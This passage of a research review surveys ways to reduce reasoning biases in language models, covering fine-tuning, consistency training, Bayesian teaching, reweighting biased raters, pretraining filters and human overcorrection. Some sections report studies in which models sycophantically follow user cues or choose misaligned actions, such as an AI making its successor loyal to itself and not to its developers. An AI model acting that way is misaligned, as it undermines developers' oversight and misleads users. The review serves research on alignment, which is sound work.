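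The bias may still not be exactly zero. At ρ = 0, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.02, and all six estimates are slightly negative. The coefficient is also hard to interpret once the forecasts are nearly right, because it depends on the two-step forecasts as well as the one-step ones, so the spread of the forecasts is a clearer measure. At ρ = 0, the right forecast is always 0, and fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation of the model's one-step forecasts from 18.9 to 4.0. At ρ = 0.6, rational forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 15, and the model's fell from 24.9 to 14.8. The two-step forecasts improved less. At ρ = 0 they should also be 0, but after fine-tuning they averaged 6 with a standard deviation of 12.

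The wording of the question may have contributed to the original bias. A model asked to forecast a change can easily answer "no change", which repeats the latest value. A forecaster who always did this would have a b of −(1 − ρ)/2, or −0.5 when ρ is 0, close to the −0.456 that Gao and colleagues measured. But at ρ = 1, where repeating the latest value is the best forecast and would give a b of 0, the model's b was −0.260, so it must have been doing something worse than repeating. Gao and colleagues asked for changes because people who look at a graph seem to start from its last point, and they don't report results for a version that asks for levels.

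### Stock returns

The second test used real data, for which nobody knows the best forecast. Gao and colleagues gave the model a stock's returns over the past twelve months and asked it to predict the next month's return. They left out company names and dates so that the model could not recall what had happened. The stocks came from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The training data covered 2001 to 2011, the validation data 2012 to 2015 and the test data 2016 to 2024. The training targets were the actual next-month returns.

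They then measured how strongly the forecasts depended on each past month's return. The weight on the latest month was 0.394, so a stock that had just gained 10% received a forecast 3.94 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical stock that had stayed flat. They also checked whether higher forecasts went with higher actual returns.

| Version | Weight on last month's return | Actual return per point of forecast |
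|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.394 | −0.074 |
| Told to be a rational investor | 0.430 | −0.068 |
| Warned about extrapolation | 0.234 | −0.098 |
| After fine-tuning | −0.120 | 0.136 |

Stocks that the original model favoured did slightly worse than the others. After fine-tuning, the model predicted that recent winners would fall back a little, and the stocks it favoured did slightly better. Returns in the test period tended to reverse, with a weight of −0.048 on the latest month, though this was only marginally significant. The section on overcorrection discusses whether the fine-tuned model's weight of −0.120 is too negative.

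The forecasts were still poor in other ways. They explained about 0.1% of the variation in returns, which is unsurprising for stocks. They averaged 2.9% a month, or about 41% a year compounded, while actual returns and the original model's forecasts both averaged 1.1% a month. Fine-tuning reduced extrapolation but made the forecasts too high on average, which the test for extrapolation does not measure.

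### What "out of sample" means here

Gao and colleagues write that both corrections hold out of sample, and they kept their test data strictly separate from their training data. However, the first test uses new series with the same six values of ρ, average, amount of noise and prompt, and the second uses later years of the same index. Neither test shows whether the model would avoid extrapolating in a task outside its fine-tuning, such as judging a company from an article about its recent sales. They also do not report applying a model tuned on number series to stocks, or the reverse.

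Gao and colleagues also argue that LoRA preserves a model's other abilities because it freezes the original weights. But they report no test of those abilities, and the added matrices act on every prompt, not only on forecasts.

### Syllogisms with invented words

When logic determines the correct answers, a developer can write training examples with meaningless content. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024) filled the 64 forms of syllogism with made-up words such as "schluiev" and "cycleewn", so that no conclusion could be believable or unbelievable. Given two premises, the model chose from eight possible conclusions and "Nothing follows", which is correct for 37 of the forms.

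They tuned two base models, Pythia-1.4B and LLaMA-3 8B, with LoRA. Each of the 100 passes through the training data included every form once, with new words each time, for a total of at most 6,400 examples. They kept the version that did best on a validation set with unfamiliar made-up words, then tested it on real words.

| Model and method | Valid, believable conclusion | Valid, unbelievable conclusion | Nothing follows |
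|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, reasoning step by step | 70.7% | 52.6% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, five worked examples of the same form | 77.2% | 73.1% | 1.4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, fine-tuned | 94.9% | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B, reasoning step by step | 31.1% | 33.0% | 1.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B, five worked examples of the same form | 43.1% | 36.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B, fine-tuned | 91.5% | 90.7% | 94.0% |

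Fine-tuning eliminated LLaMA's 18-point gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Before fine-tuning, the models almost never answered "Nothing follows", even after five examples with that answer. Fine-tuning fixed this too.

However, the scoring was generous, because models could write several conclusions and an answer counted as correct if any one of them was. After fine-tuning, Pythia contradicted itself in 74% of its answers to believable syllogisms, up from 19%, mostly by adding "Nothing follows" to another conclusion. LLaMA almost never did this. When Bertolazzi and colleagues counted only the first conclusion, the fine-tuned LLaMA scored 81% on valid believable syllogisms and 90% on valid unbelievable ones.

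A small content effect may also remain. In 4.3% of cases, the tuned LLaMA wrote a believable conclusion where an unbelievable one was correct, and it made the opposite mistake in 1.1%. Another language model classified these conclusions with about 93% accuracy, so the difference may be due to classification errors. The test set also lacked one of the four usual combinations, invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

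The training set included all 64 forms, so the models could have learned which answer goes with each form without learning any logic. Testing them on longer arguments partly checks for this. On made-up words, LLaMA scored 99% with two premises, 94% with three and 85% with four. Pythia's score fell from 83% to 54%. Both still did much better than without fine-tuning, but the drop suggests that some of what they learned was specific to two-premise patterns. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the made-up words forced the models to rely on form, but they did not fine-tune on real words, so they can't tell how much the made-up words mattered.

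### Training without right answers

Many questions have no formula or rule that produces the right answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, got around this for misleading cues by taking the targets from the model itself. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo a question, kept its step-by-step response y, added a cue to the question, and trained the model to give the same response y to the altered question x′. Training minimises

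−Σ log P(y | x′)

which makes the original response more probable despite the cue. The cue was a user's suggestion, such as a remark that the answer might be B, in 64 paraphrases and a negated form. They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

They used 10,000 such pairs, half without step-by-step reasoning, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions that the model had answered itself. As a control, they tuned another copy on the model's responses to unaltered questions. The results below are averages over eight training runs per method. The score is how much more often a model gives a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushes it toward that answer than when it doesn't. For the "are you sure?" and position tests, the score is how often the model changes its answer.

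| What pushes the model | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's suggestion (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| A user asks "are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A wrongly labelled example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square that marked right answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Bets judged by their outcome in the examples | 34 | 33 | 25 |
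| A wrong answer already attributed to the model | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Training on one cue reduced the bias from seven of the other eight cues more than the control did. The average bias fell by 37%, but about a third of that drop also occurred in the control, which had seen no cues. When the training data was less varied, with a single wording of the suggestion, the average fell by only 20%. Transfer was weakest for the order of options, and Chua and colleagues point out that this bias has no separate piece of text for the model to learn to ignore.

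The method trains the model on its own clean responses, so it also passes on any mistakes in them. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training worsened misaligned behaviour that a model already had. This probably happened because the clean responses contained the behaviour.

In an earlier paper, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) found that small models trained on synthetic texts had inconsistent beliefs, which gradually became more coherent when the models trained on their own generated texts.

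### Newer versions of consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to Google's Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested a version that matches activations instead of words. It penalises the squared difference between the model's activations on the prompt with the cue and the original model's activations on the clean prompt, measured over the text that ends both prompts.

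A preliminary experiment suggested that activation consistency training could work. Copying clean activations into Gemma 2 2B at every layer while it read a prompt with a user's wrong suggestion raised the rate at which it resisted the suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying them at only one layer raised it to 65%. The training makes the model produce such activations by itself, turning a temporary intervention like those in the steering experiments into a change in the weights.

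Both versions reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions about equally well, and neither lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. Irpan and colleagues also trained the same models on the responses that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5. These older responses worked less well than fresh ones in every model, though in the smallest model they worked equally well against wrong suggestions. Old responses can lower a better model's performance to that of the model that wrote them, which is a risk for any developer who reuses corrected examples. The tests on suggestions used the same kind of cue as the training, on different questions, and Gemini ran with its thinking mode off. The tests therefore don't show whether the transfer to other biases that Chua and colleagues found also occurs in newer models.

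*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares four kinds of consistency training on five models, and scores the bias targeted in training separately from other biases. Before training, the models agreed with the user on about 90% of sycophancy questions, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, so the problem is still worth correcting.

### Copying an ideal reasoner's guesses

To correct biases in how a model updates its beliefs, a developer can write a program that updates beliefs correctly and train the model to copy it. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a flight-booking task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user wanted. It has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure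 time. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without this training often take shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

The program, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, begins with 624 possible sets of preferences and treats them as equally likely. After each choice it applies Bayes' rule:

P(preferences | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences) · P(preferences)

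Simulated users always choose the flight that suits them best, so each choice rules out every set of preferences that would have led to a different choice. If a user picks a $750 direct flight over a $100 flight with two stops, the program eliminates every set that would have favored the $100 flight. It then recommends the flight with the highest average value across the remaining sets.

Qiu and colleagues trained models on ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 users. One version copied the program's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. The other copied an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The table gives the share of correct recommendations after five rounds on flights and in the final round on two tasks outside the training data. Guessing would score about 33% on flights.

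| Model | Task | Original | Trained on the oracle | Trained on the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| | Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| | Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | Flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| | Hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| | Web shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| | Hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| | Web shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

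The program itself scored 81% on flights, and human participants who took the assistant's role scored 47%. Training on the educated guesses worked better than training on the right answers in all nine comparisons. This is probably because each guess follows from what the model can see in the conversation, while the user's true choice in the first round does not. A model trained to produce the true choice learns to be confident without evidence. Gao and colleagues similarly trained on the best forecast for each number series. For stocks, they had to use the actual outcomes, which makes that test closer to oracle teaching.

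The transfer to web shopping is the most useful result, because the products are real and Qiu and colleagues could not write an ideal program for them. Training directly on shopping data still worked better. When 500 human participants acted as the users, the models trained on the program again beat those trained on the oracle, but they beat the original models only in some model families. The original models did well because most people want cheaper flights, so the shortcut was usually right.

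### Whether the tuned model uses its beliefs

A model could copy the program's recommendations without holding anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, October 2026) examined this in the Gemma models from the flight experiment. The researchers trained probes to read a model's estimate of the user's preferences from its activations. They then replaced part of those activations with an average pattern for a different preference, and checked whether the recommendation changed when the new preference called for it. The model trained on the program got this right 77% of the time, and the one trained on the oracle did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Using a random vector of the same size instead changed almost no answers.

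Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed the probed beliefs into the program's formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on the program, this matched the program's choices 86% of the time, barely more than the 84% for the model's own choices. For the model trained on the oracle, it raised agreement from 69% to 78%, so that model contained information about the user that its choices did not reflect. Training on the program therefore improved both the beliefs and their use. The evidence covers only the flight task, and the intervention worked only when it covered several layers and many tokens at once.

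### Discounting biased raters

Preference tuning can introduce biases through its raters, so a developer might correct the ratings before they reach the model. In the usual method, a separate network called a reward model learns to score responses from people's comparisons. It assumes that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' scores and β is the rater's assumed rationality. A high β means that the rater nearly always picks the better response. A β of 0 means that the rater is tossing a coin, so the comparison contains no information. Developers normally use one value of β for every comparison.

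Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the preferred response reflects a cognitive bias, and the new value is

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ sets the point at which a comparison starts to lose weight and k sets how abruptly. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a comparison with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05. The second hardly affects the reward model. Because D concerns the response that the rater chose, a sound choice in a tricky situation keeps its full weight.

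They tested this on scenarios by Malberg and colleagues, which they had special permission to use for training, and on 205 questions by Zhong and colleagues. The raters were simulated, and in the main experiment these raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

Before any tuning, Mistral 7B chose the unbiased answer on Malberg's scenarios 42.4% of the time. After tuning on these ratings, it did so only 1.8% of the time with a fixed β of 1, and 67.6% with a variable β. When biased and unbiased preferences were equally common, the figures were 47.9% with the fixed β and 82.7% with the variable β. In Qwen3-8B, tuning with a variable β raised the figure from 45.8% to 60.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change significantly.

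Most of the correction comes from the judge. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the tuned model improved by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised little better than chance, the improvement was at most one point. The judge also needed about 20 labelled examples of each bias, because its verdicts on some biases were consistently reversed. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so it is unclear whether it works better than discarding the comparisons that the judge flags. Real raters would also make more varied mistakes than the simulated ones.

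Training on the 205-question set transferred only slightly to Malberg's anchoring scenarios. After training, a model chose the unbiased answer on 44.3% of them, up from 37.7%. The gain was statistically significant, but choosing at random between the two options would score 50%.

### Data needed and distance travelled

| Method | Source of the right answers | Training data | Furthest test from the training data |
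|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, forecasts | A formula, or actual outcomes | About 30,000 forecasts for the number series | New series of the same kind, and later years of the same stock index |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues (2024), syllogisms | Rules of logic | 64 forms with new words in each of up to 100 passes | Real words, and arguments with up to four premises |
| Chua and colleagues, consistency | The model's own clean responses | 10,000 pairs and 10,000 ordinary instructions | Eight other cues on new question sets |
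| Qiu and colleagues, Bayesian teaching | An ideal program for one simple task | 6,240 five-round conversations | Shopping for real products, and human users |
| Horter and colleagues, rater rationality | A judge model that recognises the bias | Pairs of answers with simulated ratings, and a few labelled examples per bias | Anchoring questions from another dataset |

The two methods with the widest transfer teach habits that apply to many tasks. Consistency training teaches a model to ignore stray hints, and Bayesian teaching teaches it to learn gradually from evidence. The models in the forecasting and syllogism studies may have learned something equally general, but the tests were too similar to the training data to show it. The amount of data seems to matter less, since the forecasting study used the most examples among methods with a fixed number and tested transfer the least.

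The type of bias limits which training method can be used. Consistency training needs a version of the question without the biasing feature. When a user has added a stray suggestion, removing it gives that version. Forecasting questions have no such version because the trend is part of the evidence, and framing questions have none because neither wording is neutral.

A formula or an ideal program avoids these problems but exists only for simple tasks. Bayesian teaching gets around this by training on a simple task with an exact solution and then testing on a complicated one. Nobody seems to have tried this for extrapolation. The number series that Gao and colleagues used would be a natural training task, and company forecasts would be an obvious test.

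## Changing what a model learns in pretraining

Fine-tuning corrects a model that has already learned its biases, but a developer could instead change the pretraining so that the model never learns them. This is attractive because Itzhak and colleagues found that a tuned model's pattern of biases depends more on its base model than on its tuning data. Researchers have tried changing pretraining text to remove dangerous knowledge and to make models less willing to misbehave, and they have trained models on formal logic after pretraining. Nobody seems to have tried changing pretraining to prevent a reasoning bias.

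### Removing, rewriting, adding or penalising

The simplest option is to delete texts that show biased reasoning and pretrain on the rest. A developer who wants to keep the facts in those texts can have a language model rewrite them without the faulty argument. Developers can also keep the biased texts but put a special marker in front of them, so that the model learns them as a separate kind of writing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites earlier work that marked toxic text this way. Another option is to leave the existing text alone and add new text containing correct reasoning.

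The last option changes the training objective. Pretraining minimises a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For belief bias, a developer could add a penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + λ(p_b − p_u)²

Here p_b is the probability that the model calls an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, p_u is the probability for an argument of the same form with an unbelievable conclusion, and λ is the penalty's weight. The developer has to write matched pairs of arguments, so the penalty covers only the biases and tasks that someone thought of. A cruder method, loss masking, ignores the model's errors on chosen tokens. The model still reads those tokens but isn't trained to predict them.

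### Filtering out a topic

The best evidence that filtering works comes from research on dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon. Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program kept every pretraining document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. The strict filter deleted the rest. In the final stage of pretraining, a milder filter passed the suspicious documents to a small classifier and deleted only the ones it flagged, which reduced the share deleted from about 9% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

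O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They chose tokens because models learn even from short fragments of text. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text so badly that an unfiltered model could match it with about a 7,000th of the computing power. After document filtering, an unfiltered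 model needed about a 30th. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and about as well as before on other subjects. Filtering also became more effective as models grew.

### Why a way of arguing is harder to filter

These filters work because a topic has its own vocabulary. A document about pathogens usually contains the word "pathogen", but a document that favours believable conclusions has no such giveaway, and it may not contain a mistake at all. Suppose a corpus includes 100 arguments, and the surrounding text correctly says whether each one is valid. The numbers are invented:

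| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | 72 | 8 |
| Unbelievable conclusion | 6 | 14 |

A model that ignores logic and calls an argument valid whenever its conclusion is believable will be right 86 times out of 100. Pretraining rewards this shortcut even though every document is correct, so error-free text can produce the content effect that Lampinen and colleagues described. A filter for faulty reasoning would remove nothing. To make the shortcut right only half the time, the developer would have to delete 72 of the 86 arguments on which it works, or write 72 new ones on which it fails.

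Extrapolation bias raises a similar problem. An article that describes three good quarters and expects a fourth contains no error, and its forecast may come true. Deleting all such articles would also remove much of what the model could learn about finance.

The filter may itself be biased. Judging the quality of an argument requires a language model, and a model with belief bias would tend to flag valid arguments with absurd conclusions and pass fallacies with believable conclusions. The judge model that Horter and colleagues used barely recognised some biases, even in short scenarios written to test for them.

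Some biases may not come from copying people. In Kraishan's tests, most biases ran in the opposite direction from people's, and deleting examples of human mistakes from the training data is unlikely to fix the model's opposite ones. Other biases may come from the network's design, which filtering the data can't change. Song and colleagues also warn that cognitive biases often return in new contexts, even after a correction has worked in one setting.

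Filtering might make a model worse at recognising bad arguments, because it would see few or none in pretraining. Rathi and Radford cite two studies in which removing undesirable text from pretraining made it harder to teach models to refuse requests on the same subject, though their own medical filter did not cause this problem.

### Proofs about hamburgers and earthquakes

If a model's reasoning biases come from seeing too few examples of strict reasoning, a developer can generate more. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that generates such examples, described in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*.

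1. It starts from the axioms of first-order logic, a small set of basic rules. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, anyone can build every valid deduction in this logic from them.
2. It chooses rules at random and joins them into a proof with several steps.
3. It adds distractors, which are irrelevant facts that resemble the useful ones. If the proof needs "A and B together imply C", a distractor might be "A and C together imply B".
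4. It turns the formulas into English with templates such as "If A, then B" and "A leads to B", and fills them with random statements.
5. It presents the facts and a hypothesis, followed by the proof and an answer of "proved", "disproved" or "unknown". For "unknown", it leaves out some of the facts that the proof needs.

The random statements are built from phrases such as "an earthquake occurs", "the year ends" and "the hamburger". A model might have to treat it as true that if an earthquake occurs, the year ends. Facts about earthquakes don't help, so the model has to follow the rules.

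In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) give another argument for random content. If every example of a rule mentions the Earth, the examples fit both the general rule and a narrower one that works only for statements about the Earth, and nothing in them would lead a model to learn the general one instead. Examples on arbitrary subjects rule out the narrower rule.

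In the 2023 study, T5 trained this way did better than versions without the training on other sets of deduction problems, including one written by people. For the 2024 study, Morishita and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary from about 15,000 words to 100,000 and the set of rules from 13 to about 50. They also made the distractors more deceptive. For example, if C follows only from A and B together, the facts might include A but not B, and the model has to learn that C does not follow.

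They used 100,000 of these examples, about 100 million tokens, to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta had already pretrained the larger one on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as much text. Because this was extra training on finished models, it shows little about the effect of including the proofs in pretraining. The table gives average accuracy on groups of tests, with five worked examples in each prompt.

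| Tests | Llama 3.1 8B before | After | Llama 3.1 70B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics | 39.6% | 43.2% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Computer code | 35.4% | 38.0% | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Everyday inference | 65.4% | 70.7% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.3% | 65.5% | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The gain on everyday inference is reassuring because these questions need common knowledge, such as the fact that someone who is dancing is moving, so the models had not learned to ignore what sentences are about. Morishita and colleagues had to protect that knowledge with a training method that keeps the weights close to their original values. Without it, the models did worse than with no extra training.

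These gains don't show that belief bias fell. In the body of the paper, Morishita and colleagues report only accuracy and do not compare believable with unbelievable conclusions. A model can become better at logic while its preference for believable conclusions stays the same. Morishita and colleagues also tested a version of the corpus with a vocabulary of only 100 words, and the 8B model scored the same 52.2% on logic. Both versions used random statements, so the experiment can't show whether random content works better than ordinary content.

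Bertolazzi and colleagues made that comparison for the models they fine-tuned on invented words. Morishita and colleagues have released their trained model, so someone could easily make the same comparison for it.

### A change to pretraining that lasted

The cleanest experiment on pretraining concerns a model's behavior rather than its reasoning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One version had the ordinary text, and another had most discussion of AI removed. The other two had the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic stories, articles and lectures, in which AI systems behaved well for one version and badly for the other.

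They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against what the developers wanted. The new scenarios came from sources that Tice and colleagues had not used for the synthetic text.

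| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic text | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Since the models had the same design and post-training, the pretraining text is the most likely cause of the difference, although Tice and colleagues trained each version only once.

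Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Many of the added stories describe an AI that considers the wrong action and explains why it chose the right one. A version for reasoning might present a tempting fallacy and explain why it fails. However, pretraining text does not always have the expected effect. After post-training, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text.

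A disposition may also be easier to change this way than a reasoning bias. The added text described the behaviour that the questions tested, so the model only had to choose the kind of action it had read about. To overcome belief bias, a model has to work out whether a new argument is valid, and reading that good reasoners ignore believability does not teach it how to do that.

### How well added text survives later training

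Tice and colleagues found that the text also works when a model reads it late in training. One model read 500 million tokens of the stories in the last 1% of its training before tuning and chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training. A comparable model that had read them throughout pretraining did so 13.2% of the time. A developer could therefore add such text to an existing base model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers call this midtraining and have since tested how well its effects last.

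For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same stories, then trained it to reason. The stories still made some difference on the scenarios Tice and colleagues had written. But on realistic conversations and tasks, a model that had read about well-behaved AI did no better overall than one that had read about badly behaved AI.

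Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few later examples can undo the effect of a large amount of added text. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the tuning examples with ones that favoured saving money, this fell to 13%.

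In conversation, the model continued to explain and endorse the charter as before. A developer who added essays about belief bias to the training text could similarly end up with a model that explains the bias well but still accepts believable fallacies. Baines and colleagues also found that added text worked less well when it described a rule without showing anyone apply it. This favours worked proofs over essays. They cite work by Mayne and colleagues in which models failed to learn negations from their training text, which could be a problem for essays that explain why an argument is *not* valid.

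Late additions may be especially weak against a bias the model already has. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that synthetic documents could steer a model when they introduced a new association but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one. The fictional charter was new to the model, but a preference for believable conclusions would have been learned from trillions of tokens. Text mixed in from the start of pretraining would not have to override anything, although it would still compete with all the ordinary text.

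Added text does have some advantages over tuning alone. Anthropic researchers trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents before fine-tuning it to behave well. The combination beat fine-tuning alone at every amount of tuning data they tried, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, found that later tuning on unrelated, harmless data could erase a behaviour, but the behaviour survived better if midtraining had come first.

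### Costs, side effects and the missing experiment

Filtering takes little compute compared with pretraining, but it can also remove useful text. Rathi and Radford found that the more medical text a filter caught, the more it damaged the model's knowledge of biology, though filtering by token did less damage than filtering by document. Adding text can also make a model less capable. The models that Tice and colleagues trained on stories of well-behaved AI scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the score fell from 66% to 55% when the stories were included throughout pretraining. Each version was trained only once, so some of that drop could be chance.

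Rewriting the pretraining corpus would take the most compute. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, and rewriting their entire main corpus would have required about 45 times as much. The model that does the rewriting could also pass on its own biases. Gupta and colleagues suspected that the tuned models that wrote some of Qwen's pretraining data had done this.

No published experiment seems to have pretrained the same model design on two bodies of text that differ only in whether they contain biased reasoning. Itzhak and colleagues ruled it out as too costly, but it now looks feasible at the size Tice and colleagues used. Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. If an hour costs $2 to $3, each model would cost $40,000 to $60,000, which is far more than fine-tuning but affordable for a well-funded laboratory.

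For belief bias, researchers could pretrain one model on ordinary text plus 1% arguments in which validity and believability are unrelated, and another on the same text plus 1% arguments with the same logical forms, in which most valid conclusions are believable and most invalid ones are not. After tuning both models identically, they would compare the models' accuracy on all four kinds of syllogism, using logical forms and subjects absent from the added text. They would need several runs of each version, and models large enough to do the task. In Rathi and Radford's tests on medical exams, models below 1.8 billion parameters scored too low for the results to be meaningful.

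## Checking for overcorrection

A fix for a bias can go too far in two ways. The model can acquire the opposite bias, as GPT-3.5 did on the admissions questions of Echterhoff and colleagues, where its framing gap changed direction. It can also stop using a rule of thumb where the rule is sound. For example, a forecaster trained never to project a trend would do badly on a series whose trends persist.

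The test that revealed the original bias can easily miss both reversal and suppression. Reversal looks like a small remaining bias if researchers ignore the sign of the score, and suppression affects questions that researchers have no reason to include in a test of the bias.

### Why people overshoot

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed attempts to correct mental contamination, their term for unwanted judgements that come from mental processes people don't notice or can't control. According to their findings, quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), when researchers drew people's attention to a biasing influence, some people removed its effect, some adjusted too little, some adjusted too much and some did not adjust at all. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder. If they realise that something arbitrary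 put kindness in their minds, they often rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

*Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) explains such results with the flexible correction model. To correct a bias, people have to look for one, find a possible source, and form a belief about its direction and size. They then need the motivation and ability to adjust by that amount. Because they correct for the bias they think they have, they reverse a bias when they overestimate it and create one when they had none.

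An experiment with 56 students at Ohio State University produced a bias in this way. Each student read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams, by a speaker who had either praised or insulted the university's students. Half expected the exams to start the next year, which gave them a reason to read carefully. The rest expected them in ten years and had to memorise a seven-digit number. Without further instructions, the distracted students supported the exams much more when the speaker had praised the university's students (12.1 against 6.0, on a scale from −16 to 16). The speaker hardly affected the careful readers (9.0 against 8.4).

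Just before giving their opinions, other students in each group read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. Both groups adjusted similarly, although only the distracted readers had a clear bias to remove. Averaged over the two groups, support for the exams was 11.6 after the unpleasant speaker and 9.3 after the likeable one. These figures are rough because there were only seven students per condition.

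Petty and colleagues analysed some later sessions separately because Ohio State's football team had just lost to Michigan, where the speaker used to work. The instruction had no effect on the students in those sessions, perhaps because they thought their dislike of the speaker was justified.

People often overcorrect for a bias because they can't easily estimate its size, according to *Reactance to Transgressors*. They can also overcorrect when they discard information. *Overcorrection* describes two job candidates who each had two positive letters of recommendation, but one also had a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant. People rated that candidate higher, although the relevant information was the same for both.

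A prompt that warns a language model about a bias has a similar weakness, because it tells the model at most the direction of the bias, not how much to adjust. Fine-tuning on a formula teaches the model how much to adjust, and deleting whatever triggers the bias from the question removes the need to adjust.

### A debiasing instruction that changed the answers

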